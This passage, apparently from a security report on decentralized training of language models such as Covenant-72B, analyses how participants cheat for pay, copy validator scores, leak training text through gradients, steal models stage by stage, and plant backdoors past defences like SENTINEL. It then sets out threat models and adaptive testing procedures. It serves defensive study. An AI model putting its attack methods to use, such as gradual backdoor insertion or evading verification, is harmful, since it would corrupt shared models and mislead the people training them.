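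Testing five workers per round also leaves long gaps between tests of the same worker. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated profile of the project, says that about 200 GPUs took part and that a round lasted 84 seconds. If each GPU belonged to a separate worker, the main test would reach each worker about once every 40 rounds, or 56 minutes. The profile describes participants who earned a high score and then switched off their machines. The quick checks always include the top 15 workers, so they should soon catch a machine that is off. A machine that stays synchronized with the model but uploads something that took little computation could go undetected until its next main test.

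Another weakness is that Gauntlet rewards immediate improvement. During the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run, but the finished models had similar benchmark results. Lidin and colleagues suggest that workers processed extra text or tuned their settings for quick gains, which would have earned money whether or not they lasted.

In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 workers uploading per round, but only 16.9 had their uploads used, which left about 31 percent of uploads unused. Each round had room for 20 uploads, so many of the unused ones probably failed a check rather than ranking too low. The reasons included poor quality and suspected copying, but without a count for each, we can't use the 31 percent to estimate cheating.

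A pay score is also a poor defence against sabotage. Learn Bittensor reports that on one Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole network by sending gradients with very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Both runs rescaled uploads before averaging them because a single oversized upload can do damage before the sender's score falls.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a cheat gains g if nobody notices, loses s if caught, and has a chance q of getting caught. On average, cheating pays if

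(1 − q)g > qs.

A machine for Covenant-72B costs around $50 an hour to rent, and a round took about 21 minutes, so a worker who copied an upload instead of renting the machine would save about $18 per round. If the validator catches 10 percent of copies, the expected gain from copying is 0.9 × $18, or $16.20, and the penalty has to exceed $162 to make cheating unprofitable. The penalty has to exceed $18 if the validator catches half of the copies, and $1,782 if it catches only 1 percent.

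The Gauntlet paper describes deposits for validators but none for workers, so a worker's main penalty for cheating is the loss of future pay. Suppose an honest worker makes a profit of $5 per round and a caught cheat can never return. With 1,000 rounds left, the penalty is $5,000, which is more than enough to deter cheating at a detection rate of 10 percent. With 32 rounds left, the penalty is $160, and cheating starts to be profitable. Deterrence therefore weakens towards the end of a run. It is weak throughout if a cheat can return under a new name and quickly rebuild a good score.

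Larger penalties would help, but honest workers would sometimes pay them too. If 1 percent of honest uploads trigger false alarms, a $162 penalty costs an honest worker an average of $1.62 per round, almost a third of the profit in this example. Better detection is preferable if the coordinator can afford it.

After the 72-billion-parameter run, the project tried a harsher rule in a contest to write the most efficient training code. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, only the leader was paid, roughly $5,000 a day, and the payments stopped if the organizers detected gaming. This strongly deters the leader from cheating, but a cheat in second place has no pay to lose, and an honest leader loses pay when someone else is caught.

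### Validators who copy scores or favour workers

Several validators normally score the workers on Bittensor. The network combines their scores, taking into account how many tokens each validator has deposited, and pays validators as well as workers. Scoring takes computing power, so validators face the verifier's dilemma. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) reports that some validators copied the published scores of others and earned at least as much as honest validators.

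Copying the consensus can pay a validator more than scoring honestly, because the payment rule ignores any part of a score that exceeds the consensus. Suppose the consensus gives two workers 0.5 each, and an honest validator measures 0.6 and 0.4. The rule cuts the 0.6 to 0.5, so only 0.9 of its total counts towards its earnings. A validator that copies the consensus gets credit for the full 1.0 and has no computing costs.

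Opentensor's remedy resembles the random draw used by Gorbunov and colleagues. Each validator first publishes a hash of its scores and reveals the scores only after a deadline, so a copier has only old scores to copy. This hurts the copier only if the scores have changed in the meantime. If the same workers perform equally well for weeks, old scores are still accurate. The proof that copying loses money covers a single round and assumes that checking is cheap compared with the loss from using old scores.

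Copying can make sense even when it earns less than honest scoring. A validator that doesn't want to do the work could instead assign its tokens to an honest validator, which by default keeps 18 percent of the earnings. So copying is better for such a validator as long as it earns more than 82 percent of the normal rate. Opentensor also suggests random tests with known answers, like planting errors for a verifier to find, but leaves this for future work.

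Hiding the scores until a deadline doesn't prevent favouritism, because a validator and a worker can make a deal in advance. One validator with a small deposit has limited influence over the consensus, but a group with enough tokens could shift it. For simplicity, the 1.2-billion-parameter run relied on the validator with the largest deposit to supply the list of 15 workers whose uploads everyone applied and to tell new workers where to find the checkpoints, so bribing that validator would have been worth far more than bribing any other.

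Workers also depend on whoever controls the payment system. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to the company's projects, among other things. Steeves denied having the power to do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the projects because they weren't running, and that this changed the payments just as anyone's sale would. The article doesn't establish who was right. Even on Steeves's account, trading in a project's tokens can change what its workers earn, however well they work.

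### What gradients and activations reveal about the text

A gradient can reveal the input that produced it. Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If the error signal at the output is δ, the gradients are δx₁ and δx₂ for the two weights and δ for b. Someone who sees the gradients 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 can divide the first two by the third to recover the inputs, 3 and 5. Averaging gradients over many examples mixes the inputs and makes them harder to separate.

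Language models also leak information through their first layer, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Only the rows for tokens in the training text receive a gradient, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell which tokens the text contained. This is harder with a model like Covenant-72B, which uses the same table to predict the next token, because every row receives some gradient.

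Activations are more revealing because they belong to one text. In most language models, each activation depends only on the text up to that point. Someone who has the earlier layers can guess the text one token at a time, by trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that produces the closest match to the observed activation. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a text of 1,000 tokens would take at most 128 million guesses. A worker in the middle of a pipeline doesn't have the earlier layers, but when the coordinator is fine-tuning a public model, the worker can use the public version as a close substitute.

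*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* describes how to reconstruct training data, so a coordinator with private data should assume that the owner of a middle stage can recover at least some of the text.

Recovering a particular sentence from a Covenant-72B upload should be much harder. Each upload summarizes 30 training steps on about 11.8 million tokens and leaves out more than 98 percent of the entries. But compression alone doesn't guarantee privacy, because an upload would still be about 2 gigabytes under the published settings, roughly 40 times as large as the text it was computed from. An attacker may also want to know only whether a certain document was in the training data, which takes less information than reconstructing the document.

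This matters little for Covenant-72B, which trained mainly on public web text that the workers downloaded anyway. It would matter a great deal if a hospital fine-tuned a model on patient records in the same way, because every participant could download the others' uploads and keep them until better methods of reconstructing the records appeared.

Detection does not stop a participant who only reads. In *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) treat this attacker separately from one who corrupts the training. The coordinator has to limit what participants can see, for example by keeping private text and the model's early stages on trusted machines. Participants who run later stages can still see the activations passed to them.

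### Collecting a model stage by stage

Because a pipeline worker holds only one stage, the coordinator can plan to charge for use of the model and share the income with contributors. But a participant can leave, rejoin under a new name and receive another stage. If each assignment is random, collecting all seven stages of a model like Agora's takes 18 assignments on average, and all 16 stages of SENTINEL's grid take 54. Early in training, the weights change so quickly that stages from different days don't fit together, but they change less late in training and stop changing once the model is finished.

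*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence from Pluralis that makes stages collected at different times incompatible. Suppose stage 1 multiplies its input by 2 and stage 2 multiplies the result by 3, so the model multiplies by 6. The system picks a random number, say 5, then multiplies stage 1 by it and divides stage 2 by it. The stages now multiply by 10 and 0.6, which still makes 6. Next time it picks 0.1, and the stages become 1 and 6. An attacker who took stage 1 before the second change and stage 2 after it has 10 and 6, so the stolen model multiplies by 60 instead of 6.

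Real stages use large random matrices instead of single numbers. The workers on the two sides of a boundary apply a matrix and its inverse to their weights, then delete both matrices. These workers know the latest matrix, so an attacker who came back one change later could still match the stages. New workers must therefore wait for two changes before joining.

The method adds little overhead. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the weights every 30 seconds would slow the finished model by about 3 percent and take 10 percent more GPU memory. In training, changing them every 100 steps added 1.6 percent to the time. The final losses of three GPT-2 models were within 0.01 of those in normal training. However, the method doesn't work with AdamW, the most common training algorithm. AdamW keeps a record of squared gradients, which have lost their signs, and the system can't convert that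 record to match the changed weights. Long and colleagues used Muon instead.

### How much protection the changing weights give

Long and colleagues also tested an attacker who collected all the layers of a 1-billion-parameter model, each at a different time. At first, the combined model was no better than random weights. Repairing it by further training took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch.

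This falls short of an earlier standard. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) calls a model unextractable only if extracting it costs more than training it from scratch. Long and colleagues argue that even 10 percent of the cost of training a very large model would be more than most attackers could afford. That is reasonable for individuals, but a company that could afford the whole training run would still have reason to extract the model if doing so saved 40 percent.

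The 60 percent may also be too high for other pipelines. In the test, every layer came from a different time. A stage in Agora contains several layers that still fit together, so an attacker would have fewer mismatches to repair. An attacker could also keep the collected weights fixed and train only a matrix to connect each pair of stages. Each matrix would have about 4 million entries, compared with over a billion weights in this whole model. A coordinator should test both possibilities before relying on the figure.

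Long and colleagues describe a faster attack that works if the same text passes through the model at both times. The attacker can then compare the activations and calculate the missing matrix directly. They consider this impractical to arrange and easy to prevent.

An attacker who holds every stage at once doesn't need to repair anything. In a run with 330 workers spread over seven stages, someone with 20 randomly placed machines would have about a 70 percent chance of holding all seven. The machines would cost about $24 an hour, based on the hourly rate of $1.21 per worker that Dolatabadi and colleagues give. The estimates in *Unextractable Protocol Models* assume that 3pR is small, preferably below 0.2, where p is the attacker's share of the machines and R is the number of replicas per stage. In this run, 3pR is about 8.6. Long and colleagues suggest limiting each participant to one stage,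 but this works only if the coordinator can recognize Sybil identities. Their experiments ran on single machines, so they don't show how the method performs in an open network.

### Hiding signals also hides attacks

Measures that protect private data can make malicious updates harder to detect. Pairs of workers can hide their individual gradients by agreeing on random numbers that cancel out in the average. Suppose three honest workers have gradients of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. After adding their shared random numbers, they send 8.0, −4.9 and −0.1. The average is still 1.0, but nobody can read the individual gradients. The median is now −0.1, which has the wrong sign. If the third worker secretly subtracts 6, it sends −6.1, which looks no stranger than the other numbers, but the average falls to −1.0.

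Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, simulated several ways of hiding updates and found that stronger privacy often led to more false alarms and more missed attackers. Allouah and colleagues also found that using noise that cancels out makes training more vulnerable to malicious participants. They combine this noise with a small amount of independent noise, momentum, and robust aggregation that examines all the entries of a gradient together. Their method achieves nearly the same balance of privacy and accuracy as a trusted server, but it is designed for gradients rather than activations.

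The two defences from Pluralis would also interfere with each other. Each change of matrix in *Unextractable Protocol Models* alters the activations between stages, so SENTINEL's baseline would no longer match them. The verifier could convert the baseline if it received the matrix, but a dishonest verifier could then keep the matrices and use them to join stolen stages. Some of SENTINEL's distances, such as the sign flip ratio, would also change, so the verifier would need new tolerances. Long and colleagues assume that some system verifies the activations but don't say how it would handle the changes.

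Keeping the weights from everyone also makes it harder to look for backdoors. Testers could still send prompts to the model, but Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs the model's activations. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, and suggest that a varied group of participants monitor how the model behaves.

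## Choosing which attackers to plan for and testing a defence

A coordinator who prepared for every attack described so far would have to build and pay for many checks. Some researchers argue that much of this effort is unnecessary because papers on defences assume far more attackers than real systems face. Others accept that the attackers exist but doubt that a defence can stop them without also hindering honest participants.

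### The case for planning for fewer attackers

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, make the first argument about federated learning on phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of the participants, a common assumption in attack papers, would need 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy them at about $25 each, or break into other people's phones and keep the malicious code hidden and up to date. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 percent a realistic upper limit for attackers who only poison the data on a phone, and 0.01 percent for attackers who take over its training software, whereas earlier papers had assumed 20 to 50 percent.

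At these shares, attacks on a defended system achieved very little. One test simulated 34,000 phones learning to recognize handwritten characters, and the server picked 50 of them per round. If 0.01 percent of the phones are malicious, that makes three or four phones, and the server picks one of them in about one round in 200. Even with 1 percent malicious, robust aggregation kept the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most tests. Norm-bounding, which only shrinks updates that are too large, worked about as well as far more expensive methods. (Results for plain averaging are less clear. For the 0.01 percent case, the paper's introduction gives a drop of 10 points and its results section a drop of about 2.)

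Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reach a similar conclusion when 1 to 10 percent of participants are malicious. In one of their examples, the server picks 10 of 100 participants at random in each round. An attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four of the ten in 99 percent of rounds. Under realistic conditions, several attacks that had looked strong became unstable or visibly damaged the model. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms the paper lists offer a robust aggregation method. This suggests that platform developers don't consider such methods worth including, but it is only weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

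*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) makes the second argument. Many defences accept an update if it lies within a set distance of a reference. Participants are useful because they contribute something the others don't already know, so the limit has to allow some difference, and an attacker can exploit that allowance in every round. With a limit of 1, an attacker can move the model by 50 in 50 rounds. Raynal and Troncoso tested this on handwritten digits with 20 participants, two of them malicious. A limit of 0.5 held the attackers back for 50 rounds, but honest participants also learned nothing in that time. With a limit of 5, honest participants learned quickly when nobody attacked, but attackers could take over the model in under 50 rounds.

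A limit that adjusts based on the participants' own updates didn't solve the problem, because attackers could nearly triple it. This supports the earlier concern about SENTINEL, whose tolerance also depends on signals from the workers it checks.

The attackers in these tests see everyone else's updates before sending their own, which Chen and colleagues call impractical. This is more plausible in a run like Covenant-72B, where workers can find each other's uploads, although the upload deadline leaves little time to use them. The theorem behind the argument is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a participant who can identify every malicious update already knows enough to train a good model alone. A coordinator who supplies all the text knows enough, but lacks the computing power to do so. The coordinator could identify every false gradient by repeating all the work,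 but would then gain nothing from the workers, so the obvious compromise is to check a random sample.

Allouah and colleagues recommend weaker threat models for a related reason. Much of the theory assumes an attacker who controls a share of the workers, knows everything and has unlimited computing power, and it is very hard to protect both the model and the participants' privacy against such an attacker. They list several assumptions that make this easier, such as a trusted server, a trusted party that only shuffles messages to hide who sent them, attackers with limited computing power, or secret random numbers shared between workers. Assuming that workers can't break up-to-date encryption adds very little risk. Relying on a trusted server is riskier, because an attacker can break into it or bribe someone to misuse it.

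### Why an open, paid run is different

Dolatabadi and colleagues assumed that 25 to 37.5 percent of the workers at each open stage were malicious. In support, they cite eight earlier papers that assumed between 19 and 47 percent. They also say the purpose is to deter attackers, and that SENTINEL performs better when there are fewer of them. Citing precedents doesn't address the objection from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who criticize exactly this kind of paper. A better defence of the assumption is that an open run with 128 workers differs from a keyboard app in three ways.

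One machine in a run of 128 is 0.8 percent of the participants, 78 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who control the training software. It also takes part in every step, while the server in their test picks any given phone about once in 680 rounds.

Second, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service has already dealt with fake accounts. *XFED* (2026) points out that an attacker can run many fake participants cheaply on virtual machines, although identity checks limit this. An entry test would force the attacker to use real machines, but these are cheap to rent. If the coordinator runs the first stage and the last two, as in SENTINEL's tests, and one worker at each of the other 13 stages, outsiders fill the remaining 91 places, seven at each open stage. At $1.21 an hour per machine, an attacker can fill 23 of these places, about a quarter,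 for $28 an hour. If the coordinator places workers at random, the attacker then has about a 65 percent chance of holding at least half the workers in at least one stage. To keep this chance below 5 percent, no more than 11 of the 91 outside workers can be malicious, and an attacker can rent 12 machines for less than $15 an hour. The coordinator also pays its workers, so the attacker gets some of the money back until the verifiers notice something wrong.

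Third, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. They mention that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor even in a system with strong defences, so their reassuring results don't apply to backdoors.

Their argument is much stronger for a closed consortium, a group of known organizations such as banks or hospitals that train a model together under contract. To send false updates, a member would have to break the contract, or an outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there for much of the run. *XFED* also considers collusion unrealistic in such a group, since attacks typically need around 20 percent of the participants. Assuming that 25 percent of workers are malicious can therefore be far too pessimistic for a consortium but about right for an open run on the same number of machines.

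### An open run on the 128-worker grid

Suppose a company trains a 4-billion-parameter model on public web text, rents machines from strangers, and plans to sell access to the finished model. It divides the work as above, with 37 of its own workers and 91 from outside. The table lists the attackers the company should plan for, one row for each combination of position and goal.

| Attacker's position | Goal | Coordination | Knowledge | Check that could reveal it | What the check relies on | Cost of the check |
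|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker at an open stage | Ruin the run | None | Signals at its own stage; how the defence works | SENTINEL | Honest verifiers, an honest warm-up and an honest majority at the stage | About $5 an hour for 32 trainers |
| Several workers at one stage | Shift the baseline and get honest workers banned | One owner, many accounts | The same, pooled | Comparison with the company's worker at that stage | The company's own machines | $16 an hour, but these machines also train |
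| One worker at an open stage | Plant a backdoor | None | A published checkpoint or base model | Repeating 1% of each outside worker's updates | A correct copy of the stage and matching arithmetic | About $1 an hour |
| Any outside worker | Collect pay without working | Possibly several accounts | The payment rules | The trainers' own count of completed samples, and the repeated updates | Honest trainers | Very little extra |
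| Workers who leave and return | Assemble a copy of the model | One owner, many accounts | Weights of each stage it has held | None; regularly changing the weights makes stolen stages incompatible | Workers who delete the old matrices; a limit on accounts | About $2.50 an hour in extra training time |
| Author of a web page | Plant a backdoor | None | Perhaps the text filter | Filtering, and a search for triggers in the finished model | Poison that looks unusual; test prompts close to the trigger | One pass over the text and one search |
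| Someone with access to a trainer | Protect an accomplice or ban honest workers | One or more workers | Every signal that passes through the trainer | Signed logs, and repeated computation before each ban | Someone outside the team that runs the trainers | Storage and staff time |

The check in the third row takes little computation because the company's worker at each stage already holds the right weights. Repeating 1 percent of the updates from seven outside workers takes about 7 percent of that worker's time. Suppose an attacker must falsify 750 updates to plant a backdoor gradually, which is the number of steps in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues. If the comparison is precise enough to recognize a false update, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 1 in 1,900. If 50 false updates are enough, the attacker escapes 61 percent of the time, and the company would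 need to check a larger sample.

Excluding the company's own workers, which do useful training, the hourly checks cost about $8.50, or 5 to 6 percent of the $155 that the 128 workers cost. So cost alone is a weak reason to ignore most of these attackers. The bigger problems are that some rows have no reliable check and that changing the weights to prevent theft interferes with SENTINEL. The company would have to resolve this conflict first or decide which of the two attackers worries it more.

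The company can leave an attacker out if something other than the defence makes the attack impossible, or if it can accept the result. The table omits workers who reconstruct the training text, because the text is public, and attackers at the first and last stages, because the company runs those stages itself. If the company published the model, it could also drop the row on theft, which would remove the conflict with SENTINEL. If it stopped paying workers, it could drop the row on those who want money without working, although some people might still cheat for reputation.

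It can't drop the second row just because SENTINEL assumes an honest majority. An ordinary person could afford the $28 an hour it takes to buy a majority at some stage, so the assumption needs other support, such as a deposit or an identity check.

### The same grid run by eight laboratories

Now suppose eight laboratories each contribute 16 machines and their own text, some of it confidential. All of them will receive the finished model. Their contract names the members and sets penalties.

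The placement of the machines determines how much harm one dishonest laboratory can do. If each laboratory runs two whole stages, a dishonest one controls both of its stages, with no honest worker there to contradict it. If the laboratories place all 128 machines at random, there is a 13 percent chance that the 16 malicious machines outnumber or tie the honest ones at some stage. If each laboratory runs one row, which is a complete copy of the model, the dishonest one has exactly one worker in eight at every stage. Activations also never leave the laboratory that computed them, so the run becomes data parallelism between eight participants, who don't need SENTINEL.

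| Attacker's position | Goal | Coordination | Knowledge | Check that could reveal it | What the check relies on | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder or employee at one laboratory | Ruin the run | None | All weights, and all gradients exchanged | Robust aggregation at each stage | Most of the laboratories | Little computing, but perhaps a worse model |
| The same, or a supplier of text to one laboratory | Plant a backdoor | None | For a supplier, perhaps only the text | A search for triggers by another laboratory | Test prompts close to the trigger | One search of the finished model |
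| Someone who maintains the shared training software | Any of these | None needed, since all eight run the software | The whole system | Review of every release by a second laboratory | The reviewers | Staff time |
| A curious member | Read another laboratory's text | None | All gradients exchanged | None; the laboratories can hide individual gradients | Encryption, or shared random numbers | False gradients become harder to detect |

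Five attackers from the open run are absent here. The contract fixes the membership, so nobody can register extra accounts. Nobody works for pay, and nobody needs to steal the model because every member will receive it. No trainer sits between the stages of different laboratories, so there is no verifier to bribe and nobody can corrupt another member's activations. The laboratories may still want to record who sent which gradients, since the contract deters only those who expect someone to trace the harm to them.

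The row on shared software is new. Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that an attacker is more likely to control 10% or more of participants as an insider at the company behind the app. They add that such an insider could probably control the server too, which puts the attack outside the usual threat model. The consortium has the same weakness, because a single malicious software update could turn all eight laboratories into attackers, leaving robust aggregation no honest majority to rely on.

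Because each laboratory's text is different, the laboratories should also choose their aggregation method carefully. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared methods on an image classifier with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Accuracy was 86.6 percent with plain averaging and with norm-bounding, but only 46.9 percent with Krum. However, norm-bounding limits only the size of an update, so an intruder could still push the model in one direction through many small updates. The trigger search therefore matters even if the aggregation works as intended.

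### What a second defence adds

Two defences that each miss 10 percent of attackers will together miss 1 percent, but only if their failures are independent. If both miss the same attackers, the second defence adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) analyses combined defences for language models as an ensemble whose value depends on what its members have in common. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes three defensive layers for systems that look up documents before answering. All three layers had the same blind spot, which an attacker could find by reading the specification.

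SENTINEL and robust aggregation cover different messages, but both need most workers at a stage to be honest, so an attacker who controls more than half of a stage's workers can defeat both. Recomputing a sample of updates on a trusted machine doesn't depend on an honest majority, so it is a more useful addition than a second aggregation rule.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL together with Krum and Bulyan, a stricter method that builds on Krum. The tests used FineWeb, a collection of web text, and mixed attacks in which three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

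| Defence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL with plain averaging | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 |
| SENTINEL with Krum | 93.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 3.873 |
| SENTINEL with Bulyan | 85.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 3.883 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the robust methods have no significant effect on convergence and that the two kinds of defence complement each other. Their figures show that the two defences can run together, but the loss rose by about 0.05, several times the random variation in their repeated tests. This is probably because Krum uses only one of the eight gradients at each stage and so wastes most of the honest work.

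The three rows may also come from slightly different set-ups. The 92.3 percent recall under plain averaging fits 36 attackers caught out of 39, with eight honest workers banned. No whole number out of 39 gives the 80.6 percent recall under Krum and Bulyan, which instead fits 29 caught out of 36, with two honest workers banned under Krum and five under Bulyan.

The attackers didn't tamper with the gradient averaging, so the test gives little evidence of how well Krum or Bulyan protects the weights. There were also more attackers than the two methods are designed to handle. To tolerate f malicious workers, Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 workers in total, so with eight workers it covers two attackers. Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3, so it covers only one. A proper test would have some attackers falsify their parameter gradients while others falsify activations, first with one or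 two attackers per stage and then with three.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose 23 of the 91 outside workers are malicious, and three defences each ban 2 percent of the 68 honest ones. If each defence bans different workers, the run loses about four honest workers.

### A test procedure

Before the first run, the testers should decide which results would count as failure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this well for a different kind of defence, stating in advance what success and failure would each mean. For the open run above, the company might require that the loss rise by no more than 0.02, that the trigger work on fewer than 1 percent of test prompts, and that the checks ban no more than two honest workers. The company also needs three comparison runs: one with neither attack nor defence, one with only the attack, and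 one with only the defence. The defence-only run shows how much the defence harms the run when nobody attacks.

**Attackers who know the whole defence.** Testers who play the attackers should have the defence's code and thresholds, and a copy of it to practise on. Shejwalkar and colleagues build their strongest attacks by choosing a harmful change, then searching for the largest version that the defence still accepts. Testers attacking SENTINEL should also try to widen its tolerance and get honest workers banned.

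Attacks tailored to a defence have defeated many defences outside decentralized training. *TriShieldRAG* cites earlier findings that ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs all failed once attackers targeted the statistic each one measured, and that seven of nine defences from a single conference broke under tailored attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or largely defeated 12 well-known defences for language models. These defences protect finished models, and an attacker can usually retry against those immediately. A worker in a training run may lose an account with each failed attempt, so the results may not fully apply to training.

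A small change to an attack can make a defence penalise honest participants. When the fake hospitals simulated by Tertulino and colleagues varied their updates, those updates became less similar to each other than the real hospitals' updates were, so FoolsGold reduced the influence of the real hospitals instead.

Testers also have to decide how many times attackers can practise against a defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attackers the defence's inputs and decision rules and lets them try their attack on it for up to ten rounds. For an open run, the number of attempts allowed should depend on the price of an account. If a new account costs $10 in computing time, an attacker with $1,000 can afford 100 failures.

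Testers should place the attackers at random, with a new draw for each run. In the open run, 23 attackers would sometimes hold half of a stage, and testers should report those runs separately instead of leaving them out. They should also let the attackers choose their positions in a few runs, to see how much the defence depends on random placement. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) studies such choices in networks where participants exchange updates directly.

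**Measures other than loss.** Raynal and Troncoso show that an average error rate can make a failed defence look successful. They repeated a published experiment in which ten participants trained a model to predict diabetes, but made two of them malicious. The resulting model predicted "no diabetes" for everyone. Its error rate still settled at 32 percent, the same as the best result in the original study, because most people in the test data didn't have the disease.

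For the grid, the testers should at least measure how often a planted trigger works, how many honest workers the defence bans, how long attackers stay in the run, how much money goes to workers who did nothing, and how much pay honest workers lose through false alarms. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging a backdoor's success over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it varies, since a single measurement at the end may be unusually high or low.

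**Repeated runs.** Five runs with different random starting points are enough to detect a small change in the loss, because the loss varies little between runs. They are much less useful for detecting rare failures of a defence. If a backdoor fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it fails in all of 20 runs, the upper limit is 14 percent, and getting the limit below 5 percent takes 59 runs without a success. Few groups can afford 59 runs of a large model, so it makes sense to do most of the runs on a small model and use the large one to check that the results still hold.

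**Tests with one trusted part removed.** Every entry under "What the check relies on" in the tables is an assumption that could be false. The testers should break these assumptions one at a time to find out how badly the defence fails. For example, they could give the attackers one of the 32 trainers, let one malicious worker into the warm-up, or give the attackers five of the eight workers at a single stage. If one dishonest trainer can get a few workers banned, the company may accept the risk. If it can get every honest worker at a stage banned, the company needs a second check before each ban.

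Some of these tests will exceed the available budget. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and it discloses the one defence for which such an attack was over budget.

### Signs of an inadequate test

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed how 50 papers had tested defences for federated learning. Several of the problems they found also apply to decentralized training, and the tests described above suggest a few more. A reader should be cautious if:

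- The attacks take no account of the defence. About 40 percent of the papers used simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs. (Simple attacks are still worth including, since SENTINEL missed reversed activation gradients.)
- The task is so easy that the model might have survived without a defence. About 30 percent of the papers relied on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which models resist many attacks anyway.
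- All participants have similar data in the test but won't in practice. About half of the papers made this simplification. It is reasonable when one coordinator supplies all the text, but not for eight laboratories with their own collections.
- The only result is an average. Just 4 percent of the papers looked at how well the model worked for individual participants.
- Every stage has the same number of attackers, although the real system would place workers at random.
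- The attackers never interfere with the part of training that the defence protects, as in the test of SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan.
- The researchers adjusted the thresholds on the same attacks that they then used to report the results.
- The paper counts the attackers it caught but not the honest workers it banned.
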